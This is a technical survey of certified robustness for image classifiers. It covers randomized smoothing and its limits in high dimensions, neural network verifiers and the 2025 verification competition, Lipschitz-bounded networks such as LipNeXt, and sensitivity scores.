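Prediction without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 runs, which took 0.15 seconds, the smoothed classifier at σ = 0.25 was right on 65% of the photographs and abstained on 12%. An operator could therefore certify a test set in advance and run only the vote in deployment, but the certificates would then cover only the test images, not new ones. An attacker can also force the system to abstain by changing an input, even within the certified radius, until the vote is nearly tied.

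### Where the dimension matters

High dimension is an obstacle to large guarantees in the l-infinity norm. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a classifier that adds up all d input values and compares the sum with a threshold. Independent noise of standard deviation σ in every value typically moves the sum by σ√d, whereas an attacker who raises every value by ε moves it by εd. An ε of a few times σ/√d is therefore enough to change the smoothed classifier's majority vote.

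The same attack gives a limit for the other lp norms, where p stands for the order of the norm and not for a probability. Its lp length is ε·d^(1/p), so for p above 2 the largest radius that holds for every classifier with given vote probabilities falls in proportion to

1 / d^(1/2 − 1/p).

For the l-infinity norm this is 1/√d. For the l2 norm the exponent is zero, and Kumar and colleagues say that the l2 radius does not depend on the dimension in this way.

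Changing the shape of the noise helps little. Suppose σ = 0.5, the winning label has a probability of 99.9% and the runner-up has the remaining 0.1%. At d = 150,528, the Gaussian certificate converts to an l-infinity radius of 1.0/255. Kumar and colleagues' upper bound on this radius is 3.5/255 for a family of distributions that includes Gaussian and Laplace noise, so no other member of that family could certify a radius more than 3.4 times as large.

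Some kinds of noise give far smaller guarantees than Gaussian noise. If each value's noise is uniform between −b and b, the noisy copies fill a box, and a small shift of every value leaves almost no overlap between the old box and the new one. A classifier can then behave differently in the two boxes. Kumar and colleagues prove that such noise cannot certify an l2 radius above 2b/√d. With the same standard deviation of 0.5, this limit is 0.0045 for a 224 by 224 colour image, even if the classifier gives every noisy copy the same label.

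Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, consider noise of any distribution, including noise correlated between pixels. They show that guaranteeing an l-infinity radius ε for all classifiers requires noise whose standard deviation, in 99% of the pixels, grows at least in proportion to ε√d. They conclude that as images get larger, the noise will eventually overwhelm the useful information.

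Both results limit what a certificate can prove from votes under one noise distribution, but a certificate that uses more information about the classifier can prove more. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) describes double sampling, which also counts votes under a second, truncated noise distribution. Its developers prove that it can certify l2 radii that grow as √d, which would cancel the loss in the l-infinity norm, but the second round of sampling requires more computation.

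### Does the l2 radius shrink too?

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, state that the l2 radius also falls as 1/√d. They rely on a bound by Wu and colleagues (2021), which applies to any continuous noise distribution that is symmetric around zero. Apart from a tiny correction for estimation error, it says that the certified radius is less than

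(5/√d) × L(p),

where p is again the winning probability and L(p) is the length that the noise stays below with probability p.

The bound contains a factor of 1/√d, but L(p) also depends on d. Gaussian noise with a fixed σ has a length of about σ√d, so the two factors cancel and leave about 5σ. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.999, the bound is 2.60 for a CIFAR-10 image and 2.51 for an ImageNet photograph, which has 49 times as many values. Cohen and colleagues' certificate gives 1.55 for both. The curve that Xia and colleagues plot falls steeply because they set σ = 1/√d, so the noise in each pixel shrinks as the image grows.

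A constant l2 radius still guarantees less per value in a larger image. To keep the guarantee per value constant, σ would have to grow as √d, which Cohen and colleagues show is possible if the additional pixels are redundant. Their classifier, like the one for enlarged digits, averages each 2 by 2 block before classifying the image. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so noise with standard deviation 2σ in the large image becomes noise with standard deviation σ in the small one. The votes are therefore the same as for the small image with noise σ, and the certified l2 radius doubles because it is proportional to the standard deviation of the noise added to the input.

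Doing this twice takes an image from 56 by 56 pixels to 224 by 224. If the small image has a certified radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.25, the large one has a radius of 2 at σ = 1. Both guarantee robustness to a change of 1.3/255 in every value. The averaging argument is also a reply to the conclusion of Blum and colleagues, at least for redundant images. The noise they require does obscure each pixel, but as it grows with resolution, averaging over larger blocks keeps the remaining noise at the same level.

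Averaging only preserves the small image's guarantee per value, and that guarantee is modest. A change of 8/255 in every value of a 224 by 224 image has an l2 length of 12.2. Certifying a radius of that length with 100,000 unanimous votes takes noise of σ = 3.2, more than three times the full brightness range. Averaging 7 by 7 blocks reduces the noise to 0.46 and the image to 32 by 32 pixels. A classifier would then have to recognise thumbnails through that noise without a single error in 100,000 tries. On CIFAR-10, whose images are also 32 by 32, Cohen and colleagues used slightly more noise, σ = 0.5, and certified only 8% of the images at a radius of 1.5, or about 7/255 per value.

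Real photographs are only partly redundant, since some classes differ in fine detail that averaging removes. Higher resolution may still help. At σ = 1, the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues correctly classified 44% of the higher-resolution ImageNet photographs, with 1,000 possible classes, and 47% of CIFAR-10 photographs, with only ten. The networks and tasks differ, so this is weak evidence. If an input's values were all independent measurements, there would be nothing to average, and increasing σ would destroy information.

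### Splitting, projecting and denoising

Xia and colleagues try to avoid the effect of high dimension by splitting the image into two sub-images. One contains the two pixels on one diagonal of every 2 by 2 block, and the other contains the remaining two. A classifier labels noisy copies of each sub-image, and the method predicts the label with the highest average probability. If that label has probability p on both sub-images, the certified radius is √2·σΦ⁻¹(p), which is 41% larger than for ordinary smoothing at the same σ and p. The radius is larger because the attacker has to divide a perturbation between the two sub-images.

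However, each classifier now receives only half the pixels. If the two sub-images carry the same information, classifying one of them with noise σ is as hard as classifying both with noise √2·σ. In theory, ordinary smoothing with noise √2·σ would then have the same p and the same radius, √2·σΦ⁻¹(p), so splitting such an image has no advantage over adding more noise.

At a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, splitting raised certified accuracy from 48.4% to 52.0% with noise-trained networks, and from 54.0% to 58.4% with consistency training, which penalises a network for changing its prediction between noisy copies. At a radius of 1, the gains were 0.4 and 1.9 points. Xia and colleagues tested about 500 photographs, so differences this small could be chance. Splitting also takes two model runs per vote instead of one. They list 0% for ordinary smoothing at a radius of 2, against 21.0% to 29.0% for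 splitting. That comparison is unfair because they used at most σ = 0.5 for ordinary smoothing, which is too little noise to certify any input at that radius.

Projection goes further and discards directions altogether. Kumari and colleagues describe a method by Pfrommer and colleagues (2023) that reduces the input's dimension before smoothing, assuming that realistic images lie near a low-dimensional surface. If the classifier uses only 1,000 directions, perturbations in the other 149,528 have no effect, so the certified region extends without limit in those directions and has a much larger volume than a ball. Its radius in the most harmful direction is still σΦ⁻¹(p). Projection helps most against perturbations that move an image away from realistic inputs.

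The largest gains came from better recognition of noisy images. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues put a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, in front of a standard classifier. Each noisy copy passes through the denoiser once and then goes to the classifier. Neither network needs retraining. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports that this pipeline has a certified accuracy of 64.4% at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1, compared with the 49% and 37% that Cohen and colleagues had reached.

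The denoiser may account for only part of the improvement. The pipeline's classifier has 305 million parameters and the denoiser another 552 million, so each vote takes far more compute than a run of ResNet-50. When Xia and colleagues combined the same denoiser with a ResNet-50, they certified 46.2% at a radius of 0.5, slightly less than with a noise-trained ResNet-50 and no denoiser. Zargarbashi and colleagues used the same type of pipeline as Carlini and colleagues and got 51.6% at that radius, well below the 64.4%. The denoiser clearly lets a strong classifier be used without retraining, but it does not change the sampling limit.

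### Choosing the noise for each input

The best noise level, σ, differs from image to image. An easy image can still be classified correctly under heavy noise, which allows a large certified radius, while a difficult one can be recognised only under light noise. Choosing σ separately for each input would account for this difference, but the proof assumes that the noise has the same σ around the original and the perturbed input. The certificate therefore no longer holds if a small perturbation could change the chosen σ.

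Sun and colleagues prove that σ may vary between inputs as long as it is constant throughout each certified ball. To guarantee this, they treat the choice of σ as a classification task and smooth that classifier too. The first smoothed network selects one of a few noise levels for the image, and this selection has its own certified radius. The second predicts the label using the selected noise level. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the chances of sampling error add up. Their method is called "dual randomised smoothing", like that of Xia and colleagues, but it does not split the image.

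On CIFAR-10, certification took 22.58 seconds per image instead of 14.07, about 60% longer. Sun and colleagues report relative improvements of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% over Multiscale on ImageNet at radii of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Multiscale is an earlier method that picks the largest noise level that certifies the input. The table compares the method with the others by ImageNet certified accuracy, in per cent.

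| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained ResNet-50, best of three noise levels | 67 | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 |
| Split images with consistency training, best of four noise levels | 69.2 | 58.4 | 44.1 | 36.6 | 29.0 |
| Diffusion denoising, σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Diffusion denoising, σ = 1 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
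| Noise chosen for each input | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

At every radius in the table, diffusion denoising with one of the two fixed noise levels beats the input-dependent method, so a user who knows in advance which radius matters would do better with fixed noise. Choosing σ per input lets a single system give reasonable results over the whole range, whereas σ = 0.5 certifies nothing at a radius of 2 and σ = 1 lowers ordinary accuracy by 18 points.

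### Trading the pointwise guarantee for speed

Certification still takes a lot of computation with all of these methods. Kumari and colleagues found in their review that most improvements to smoothing add computation. Pruning a network or storing its weights with fewer bits can make each run faster, but it also changes the model, so the original certificates may not apply.

Zargarbashi and colleagues instead avoid most of the runs by using a proxy certificate, which adds noise to the input once, runs the network once and approves the prediction if the network's confidence is above a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full smoothing certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images. An approval can only be wrong for images that the full certificate rejects, so they choose the lowest threshold at which the proxy rarely approves such images.

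The rate of false approvals on clean calibration images must be lower for a larger radius, because a larger radius lets an attacker raise the chance of approval further. By the same half-space argument, keeping false approvals under attack below 5% at σ = 0.5 requires a clean rate below 2.7% for a radius of 0.14, below 0.4% for 0.5 and below 0.08% for 0.75. The calibration rule always counts one extra error to be safe, so with 500 images it cannot establish a rate below 1 in 501, or 0.2%. This is too high for a radius of 0.75, so no useful threshold exists at that radius. The table gives the share of ImageNet photographs that each method certified with a ResNet-50, whether or not the label was right.

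| l2 radius | Smoothing, 2,000 runs per image | Proxy, 51 runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.06% | 56.11% |
| 0.25 | 64.91% | 46.29% |
| 0.5 | 54.65% | 29.01% |
| 0.75 | 45.54% | none |

The method uses 50 of the 51 runs to choose the label by majority vote and one to decide on the certificate. At a radius of 0.14, certified accuracy falls from 56.08% to 48.53%. More intensive calibration, with up to 20,000 runs per calibration image, recovers some of the loss at larger radii. With this calibration and the diffusion pipeline, the method certified 38.9% of the photographs at a radius of 0.75, compared with 59.8% for smoothing.

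The proxy can also act as a filter, so that only the inputs it rejects go through the full certificate. At a radius of 0.14, this certified 72.35% of images with an average of 829 runs per image, about 2.4 times as fast as smoothing alone. It certified more images than smoothing because the proxy approved some that smoothing would have rejected, so the combined system also has only a marginal guarantee.

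That guarantee assumes that the clean inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration images. The attacker may perturb each input within the ball but may not choose which inputs arrive. Someone who could choose them could submit only images from a class on which the proxy is often wrong. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest the method for tasks that tolerate a known rate of error, such as auditing large data sets or deciding when to run the full certificate. If the input distribution changes, an operator would have to recalibrate by running the full certificate on a small set of recent images.

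## Can verifiers and Lipschitz-bounded networks reach production size?

Randomised smoothing needs only a network's outputs, but it takes thousands of runs per input and has a small chance of error. Two other approaches use the network's weights and need no sampling. A verifier is a program that calculates which outputs a trained network can produce for inputs anywhere in a perturbation ball. In a Lipschitz-bounded network, the designers fix each layer's Lipschitz constant in advance, so a single run gives both a label and a certified radius.

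Size alone does not rule out either approach. Verifiers have proved properties of a network with 138 million parameters, though some of those properties concern changes to a single pixel. One Lipschitz-bounded image classifier has 2 billion parameters, but it misclassifies 43% of undisturbed ImageNet photographs, or 59% when trained for an l2 radius of 1.

### Interval bounds on two neurons

Most verifiers rely on bound propagation, which passes input ranges through a network layer by layer to get guaranteed output ranges. A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show how it works. Each neuron computes a weighted sum z and applies a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

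- z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₁ = ReLU(z₁)
- z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and a₂ = ReLU(z₂)

The output f = 2.5 − a₁ − a₂ is the predicted class's lead over its only rival. At the input (0, 0) the lead is 2.5. Suppose each input may change by up to 1, which is an l-infinity ball of radius 1. The simplest method, interval bounds, takes four steps:

1. Each input lies between −1 and 1.
2. Each weighted sum therefore lies between −2 and 2.
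3. After the ReLU, a₁ and a₂ each lie between 0 and 2.
4. The lead f therefore lies between 2.5 − 4 = −1.5 and 2.5.

The lower bound is negative, so the method cannot certify the prediction. But a₁ reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1) and a₂ only at (1, −1), so they are never both 2. Their sum never exceeds 2, and the lead never falls below 0.5. The interval bound is looser because the method computes a separate range for each neuron and ignores the inputs they share. Multiplying Lipschitz constants gives the same poor result here, because each layer has a constant of 2 in the l-infinity norm and the product allows the lead to fall by 4.

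The slack in interval bounds multiplies with depth. Applying the layer (x₁, x₂) → (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) twice, without ReLUs, gives (2x₁, 2x₂), so inputs between −1 and 1 produce outputs between −2 and 2. Interval bounds double at each layer and give a range of −4 to 4. Every further pair of layers doubles the overestimate, so after 20 layers the computed range is 1,024 times as wide as the true one.

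### Linear bounds

A tighter method bounds each neuron by a straight line instead of a fixed number. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the graph of the ReLU never rises above the line from (l, 0) to (u, u), so

a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The lower bound a ≥ sz holds for any slope s between 0 and 1, and the verifier can pick the slope that gives the best final bound.

In the example l = −2 and u = 2, so a ≤ z/2 + 1 for both neurons. Substituting this into the output gives

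f ≥ 2.5 − (z₁/2 + 1) − (z₂/2 + 1) = 0.5 − (z₁ + z₂)/2 = 0.5 − x₁.

The second input cancels out because raising x₂ raises one neuron's sum and lowers the other's by the same amount. Since x₁ is at most 1, the lead is at least −0.5. This bound is halfway between the interval bound of −1.5 and the true minimum of 0.5, but it is still negative, so it does not give a certificate.

### Branch-and-bound

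The remaining slack comes from neurons whose weighted sum could have either sign, which verifiers call unstable. Once the sign is fixed, the ReLU either copies its input or returns zero, and neither needs an approximation. Branch-and-bound therefore splits the problem into cases by sign:

- If z₁ ≤ 0, then a₁ = 0. Since a₂ is at most 2, the lead is at least 0.5.
- If z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0, the lead is 2.5 − x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.5.
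- If z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0, the lead is 2.5 − 2x₁, which is at least 0.5.

Every case has a positive lower bound, so the prediction is certified. The first case's bound was already positive, so it needed no split on the second neuron. Skipping such splits makes the method practical, because splitting on all n unstable neurons would give 2ⁿ cases, or about 10³⁰ for 100 neurons.

According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the best tools have converged on linear bound propagation on a GPU inside a branch-and-bound search. One of the competition's benchmarks encodes 3-SAT formulas, a type of logic puzzle, as ReLU networks with one hidden layer. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also solve every 3-SAT formula quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

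Practical cases can be much easier. Three tools solved all 100 of these puzzles, which had up to 100 variables. A fourth, PyRAT, found the solution to all 50 solvable puzzles but could prove that a puzzle was unsolvable in only 9 of the other 50 cases. One example is enough to show that a solution exists, but a proof that there is none has to cover every possibility.

### What verifiers solved in 2025

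The competition ran seven tools on 25 benchmarks. Each instance consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A tool solves an instance by proving the property or finding a valid counterexample. The time limits for one benchmark could total at most six hours, and most teams chose a machine with a single 24 GB GPU. The table gives the results of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on eight of the benchmarks.

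| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values that can change | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| cGAN, image generation | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
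| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| VGGNet16, ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 1 pixel to all 150,528 values | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Verifiers have become much faster on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The first verification runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

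A tool can solve a high share of instances without proving much. On Collins Aerospace, the benchmark with the most inputs, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT solved all six instances by finding counterexamples. The traffic-sign benchmark also produced no proofs. An attack only has to find one counterexample and can follow the gradient to it in any number of dimensions, so these results are weak evidence of what a verifier could prove for a robust network of that size.

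The vision transformers are the networks in the competition closest in architecture to current large models. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and combines information between them using a mechanism called attention. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark, limited the networks to two or three layers with three attention heads each and replaced the usual normalisation with a simpler kind. The networks classify 60% to 62% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The property to be verified allows each input value to change by 1/255, which is one brightness level.

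On these networks, α,β-CROWN proved 125 of 200 instances (62.5%) within 100 seconds each, and the next best tool proved 83. The team had already removed images that an attack could flip or a simpler verifier could certify, so the 62.5% is a success rate on difficult cases, not a certified accuracy. Still, the classifier in the diffusion-denoising pipeline for randomised smoothing has 305 million parameters, about 4,000 times as many as the larger of these transformers.

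The 2025 figures may understate what current verifiers can do, because tools improve every year. A longer time limit would also allow more proofs. The organisers planned to present the next results in Lisbon on 24–25 July 2026 (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*).

### Why the number of changing inputs matters more than size

The same tool solved every instance on networks of up to 68 million parameters but left more than a third unsolved on transformers a thousandth of that size. The large networks take only five inputs, a distance and four random values. One part of the network generates an image from these inputs, and a second part estimates the distance from that image. A verifier therefore has to consider changes to only five numbers, however many pixels the network computes internally.

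With so few inputs, a verifier can also split the input ranges instead of the neurons. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 smaller boxes, each with tighter bounds. Doing the same for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image would give a 925-digit number of boxes. An aircraft maintenance network in the competition has 400 to 800 inputs, but its robustness properties allow only 2 to 16 of them to vary.

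The number of inputs that can change affects the l-infinity radius even without any search. For the earlier linear classifier, with 150,528 weights of plus or minus 0.01 and a score of 10, a shift of about 0.0066 in every value flips the prediction. If only 999 values can change, an attacker who sets each one anywhere between black and full brightness can reduce the score by at most 9.99, so the prediction is safe. The radius is therefore about 150 times larger when only 999 of the 150,528 values can change.

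The first layer of VGGNet16 uses filters that cover 3 by 3 pixels, so a change to one pixel reaches only nine positions in each of the layer's output maps, and the layer's other neurons keep their exact values. The effect spreads in deeper layers, but the verifier in the VGGNet16 result starts with far fewer uncertain neurons than if the whole image could change.

The benchmark's properties allow anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values to change. α,β-CROWN solved all 18, so it must have handled at least one in which the whole image varies. Kaulen and colleagues don't give the size of the perturbations or how many properties fall at each end of the range. The 17 proofs therefore show that a verifier can process a network with 138 million parameters, but not that it can certify one at a useful radius when every pixel varies.

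A smaller radius also makes verification easier, because it leaves fewer neurons unstable. On MetaRoom, a benchmark of indoor photographs with 5,376 input values, α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 instances. The allowed camera movements were tiny, such as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees.

Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, isolates the effect of unstable neurons by rewriting a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more of them, which makes the same property harder to prove. The difficulty of a proof thus depends partly on how a network represents its function, which training can influence. The benchmark mixes original and rewritten networks, and the winning tool solved only 171 of its 220 instances.

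### Training a network to be easy to certify

No verifier can certify a prediction that a small perturbation changes. In a benchmark by the CORA team, which develops another verification tool, α,β-CROWN proved 22 of 180 instances and found counterexamples for 131. The networks were small, with seven layers of 250 neurons, and some had been trained to make verification easier. A better verifier could have added at most 27 proofs, one for each unsolved instance.

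Certified training addresses this by including the bound in the training objective. Interval bound propagation training computes interval bounds on the network's class scores over a ball around each training image. It then combines the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible score for every other class, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error on this worst case. Interval bounds are loose on an ordinary network, but they take little compute, and the training tends to produce weights for which they are less loose.

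In the two-neuron example, halving both output weights would raise the interval bound on the lead from −1.5 to 0.5, enough for a certificate. In a real network, smaller weights also make it harder to separate the classes, which often lowers accuracy on undisturbed inputs. Both models in the vision transformer benchmark were trained mainly on attacked images. The interval objective had a weight of 0.01 in training one model and was not used for the other.

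### Layers that preserve length

Lipschitz-bounded networks build the bound into the architecture. They usually have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in the l2 norm, so the scores never change by more than the input does. The certificate is again a margin divided by a constant, but computing it takes only one run of the network and no search over cases.

Dividing a network's scores by an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant makes the network 1-Lipschitz. This keeps every prediction but shrinks the margins by the same factor, so the certified radius stays as small as before. A useful radius requires the product of the layer constants to be close to the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

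The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a loose bound on the network's constant when layers stretch different directions by different amounts. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two values by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave both values unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 10 × 10 = 100.

Orthogonal layers avoid this. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input, preserving all l2 lengths and distances. A stack of any number of such layers therefore has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, equal to the product of the layer constants. For example, the layer (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) becomes orthogonal when both outputs are divided by √2. Twenty copies of the scaled layer return the original input, and the product of their l2 constants is 1, but interval bounds would still be 1,024 times too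 wide.

A network also needs nonlinear steps, or its layers would be equivalent to a single matrix. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but sets every negative value to zero, which erases the differences between negative values. Designers of 1-Lipschitz networks therefore prefer functions such as the absolute value, which makes negative values positive without changing their size.

### How LipNeXt reached 2 billion parameters

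Keeping matrices orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation, because an ordinary gradient step makes them non-orthogonal. Earlier designs computed an orthogonal matrix from an unconstrained one at every step, using operations such as matrix inversion or Cholesky decomposition. Most had fewer than 100 million parameters, though one earlier model had 1.1 billion.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) updates the orthogonal matrix directly by multiplying it by exp(A), where A is skew-symmetric, meaning that it changes sign when its rows and columns are swapped. The exponential of such a matrix is a rotation, so the product is still orthogonal. Computing the exponential exactly takes too long, but large networks learn in small steps, so A is small and I + A + A²/2 is a good approximation. For a rotation by 0.03 radians, the approximation changes lengths by about one part in ten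 million. These errors add up, so the training program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch, a full pass through the training data.

The network also has to combine information from neighbouring parts of the image. Convolutions normally do this, but Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapping around at the edges, preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore uses shifts instead of convolutions. It moves a sixteenth of its channels one position in each of four directions, leaves the rest in place, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0% to 62.2%.

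The table compares LipNeXt with earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks on ImageNet. It gives accuracy on undisturbed images and certified accuracy, in per cent.

| Network | Parameters | Undisturbed, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Undisturbed, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| LiResNet++, with generated images | 83 million | 49.0 | 38.3 | – | – |
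| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the two radii, setting the largest training radius to 1.5 times the test radius. No single LipNeXt network therefore has both 57.0% accuracy on undisturbed images and 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1. For the 2-billion-parameter version, training for a radius seven times as large reduced accuracy on undisturbed images by 16 percentage points.

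Hu and colleagues claim that their network, LipNeXt, improves certified accuracy by 8 points at radius 1 and 3 points at 36/255. The 8-point gain comes from comparing their largest network with LiResNet, which is about 40 times smaller and is the only earlier network they list at that radius. The 3-point gain holds only against BRONet trained without images generated by a diffusion model. With those images, BRONet has 40.7% certified accuracy, half a point below the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt and slightly above the 1-billion-parameter version.

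### Does certified accuracy keep rising with scale?

To test scaling, Hu and colleagues trained networks for radius 1 on 400 randomly chosen classes of ImageNet's 1,000. The next table gives the results for networks with 32 layers. Each step in width roughly doubles the number of parameters, which ranges from about 64 million to 1 billion.

| Width | Undisturbed accuracy, % | Certified accuracy, % |
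|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5 | 22.9 |
| 1,456 | 43.5 | 24.5 |
| 2,048 | 45.8 | 26.2 |
| 2,896 | 48.5 | 28.2 |
| 4,096 | 51.7 | 30.0 |

Certified accuracy rises by 1.6 to 2.0 points with each doubling and shows no sign of levelling off. Adding depth helps less. At a width of 2,048, networks with 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 layers have certified accuracies of 22.4%, 24.7%, 26.2%, 26.9% and 26.8%. Their accuracies on undisturbed inputs are 30.7%, 43.5%, 45.8%, 47.0% and 47.5%. The 30.7% figure looks too low beside the corresponding certified accuracy and may be a misprint.

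The researchers also kept the size at 1 billion parameters and varied the shape:

| Layers | Width | Undisturbed accuracy, % | Certified accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8,192 | 49.5 | 28.6 |
| 16 | 5,792 | 50.4 | 29.2 |
| 32 | 4,096 | 51.7 | 30.0 |
| 64 | 2,896 | 51.2 | 29.6 |
| 128 | 2,048 | 50.1 | 28.9 |

Certified accuracy peaks at 32 layers but varies by only 1.4 points across the whole range, so the network's shape matters much less than its size.

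These results contradict the older view that Lipschitz-bounded networks stop improving at a modest size. Training time is not prohibitive. The 1-billion-parameter network takes 8.9 minutes per epoch on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, less than the 10.5 minutes for the much smaller BRONet.

However, scale alone is unlikely to make Lipschitz-bounded networks competitive soon. At radius 1 on ImageNet, the best smoothing pipeline has a certified accuracy of 52.4%, 30 points more than LipNeXt. It also correctly classifies 74.4% of unperturbed images, compared with LipNeXt's 41.0%. Growing LipNeXt from 1 to 2 billion parameters added 1.3 points. Even at 2 points per doubling, closing the 30-point gap would take 15 more doublings, to about 66 trillion parameters. This crude extrapolation suggests that most future improvement will have to come from something other than scale.

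Larger Lipschitz-bounded networks may need more training data. On CIFAR-10, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters without extra data reduced certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%, because the larger network overfit its small training set. Training the larger network on generated images as well raised its accuracy to 54.9%. Hu and colleagues did not use generated images to train LipNeXt on ImageNet, but such images improved BRONet there by about 3 points, so adding them may be an easy way to improve LipNeXt.

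### What a deterministic certificate costs

Unlike smoothing, a Lipschitz-bounded network gives a certificate from a single run, with no sampling error. Hu and colleagues argue that smoothing's usual 0.1% chance of error per certificate makes it unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that reducing it would require many more noisy copies. The second claim is too pessimistic when the votes are unanimous. At σ = 0.5, the same 100,000 votes can reduce the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million, while the largest certified radius falls only from 1.91 to 1.82. Smoothing's more serious drawback is the number of runs. A camera system that has to certify every frame as it arrives cannot run a large network 100,000 times per frame, but it could run LipNeXt once.

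In exchange, the operator has to accept a different and less accurate model. No Lipschitz-bounded design, including LipNeXt, can certify a network already in use, because the certificate depends on constraints that apply from the start of training. Verifiers work on existing networks, but as the competition shows, the size they can handle depends on the property and on how many neurons it leaves unstable.

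Standard attention is a particular obstacle, since most large current models are transformers. Attention multiplies pairs of quantities that both depend on the input, and the results set how much weight each part of the input receives. The rate of change of a product grows with the size of its factors, just as the slope of x² grows with x, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs. Hu and colleagues left attention out of LipNeXt because they had no straightforward way to control its Lipschitz constant. They borrowed other features of transformer design and used shifts to pass information between positions. Their architecture shows that a certifiable image classifier can have billions of parameters, but a company with a transformer in production would have to replace it to get this kind of certificate.

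## What does a sensitivity or susceptibility score tell us about a large model?

A sensitivity score can show that one version of a model reacts less to small input changes than another, and it can identify inputs that deserve a closer test. It cannot give a distance within which the prediction is guaranteed not to change, and it is often misleading for comparing models that differ in architecture, output scale or input dimension. Computing a score requires only a trained model and, usually, its gradients, so it can be done for ordinary transformers far larger than the ones that verifiers have certified.

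### The susceptibility ratio

In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting points end up far apart. *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* (Kent, 2022) gives the example of a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and keeps only the part after the decimal point. Starting from 0.37, the rule gives 0.74, 0.48 and 0.96, while 0.38 leads to 0.76, 0.52 and 0.04. If 0 and 1 count as the same point, the gap doubles at every step, from 0.01 at the start to 0.32 after five steps.

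Kent treats a neural network in the same way, with layers in place of time steps. If a perturbation of size |δ| grows exponentially, its size after l layers is |δ|e^(λl), where λ is the growth rate per layer, called the Lyapunov exponent. An attacker cares only about the total growth. The susceptibility ratio for one input x and one perturbation δ is therefore

ψ = |h(x) − h(x + δ)| / |δ|,

where h is the network's output. Sizes here are root-mean-square values, meaning the l2 length divided by the square root of the number of entries. To get a score for a whole model, Kent takes four steps:

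1. Choose test images that every trained network in the comparison classifies correctly.
2. For each image and radius, take five gradient steps that push the output as far as possible from its original value, and rescale the perturbation to the chosen radius after each step.
3. Divide the change in output by the size of the perturbation.
4. Take the geometric mean over all images and radii. The result is the model's score, Ψ.

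On a sample of 32 images, the 18-layer classifier ResNet18 amplified perturbations of size 0.0001 by a factor of about 747. This corresponds to an exponential growth rate of λ = 0.368 per layer, or an increase of about 44% at each layer. The amplification factor changed little when Kent varied the perturbation size by three orders of magnitude.

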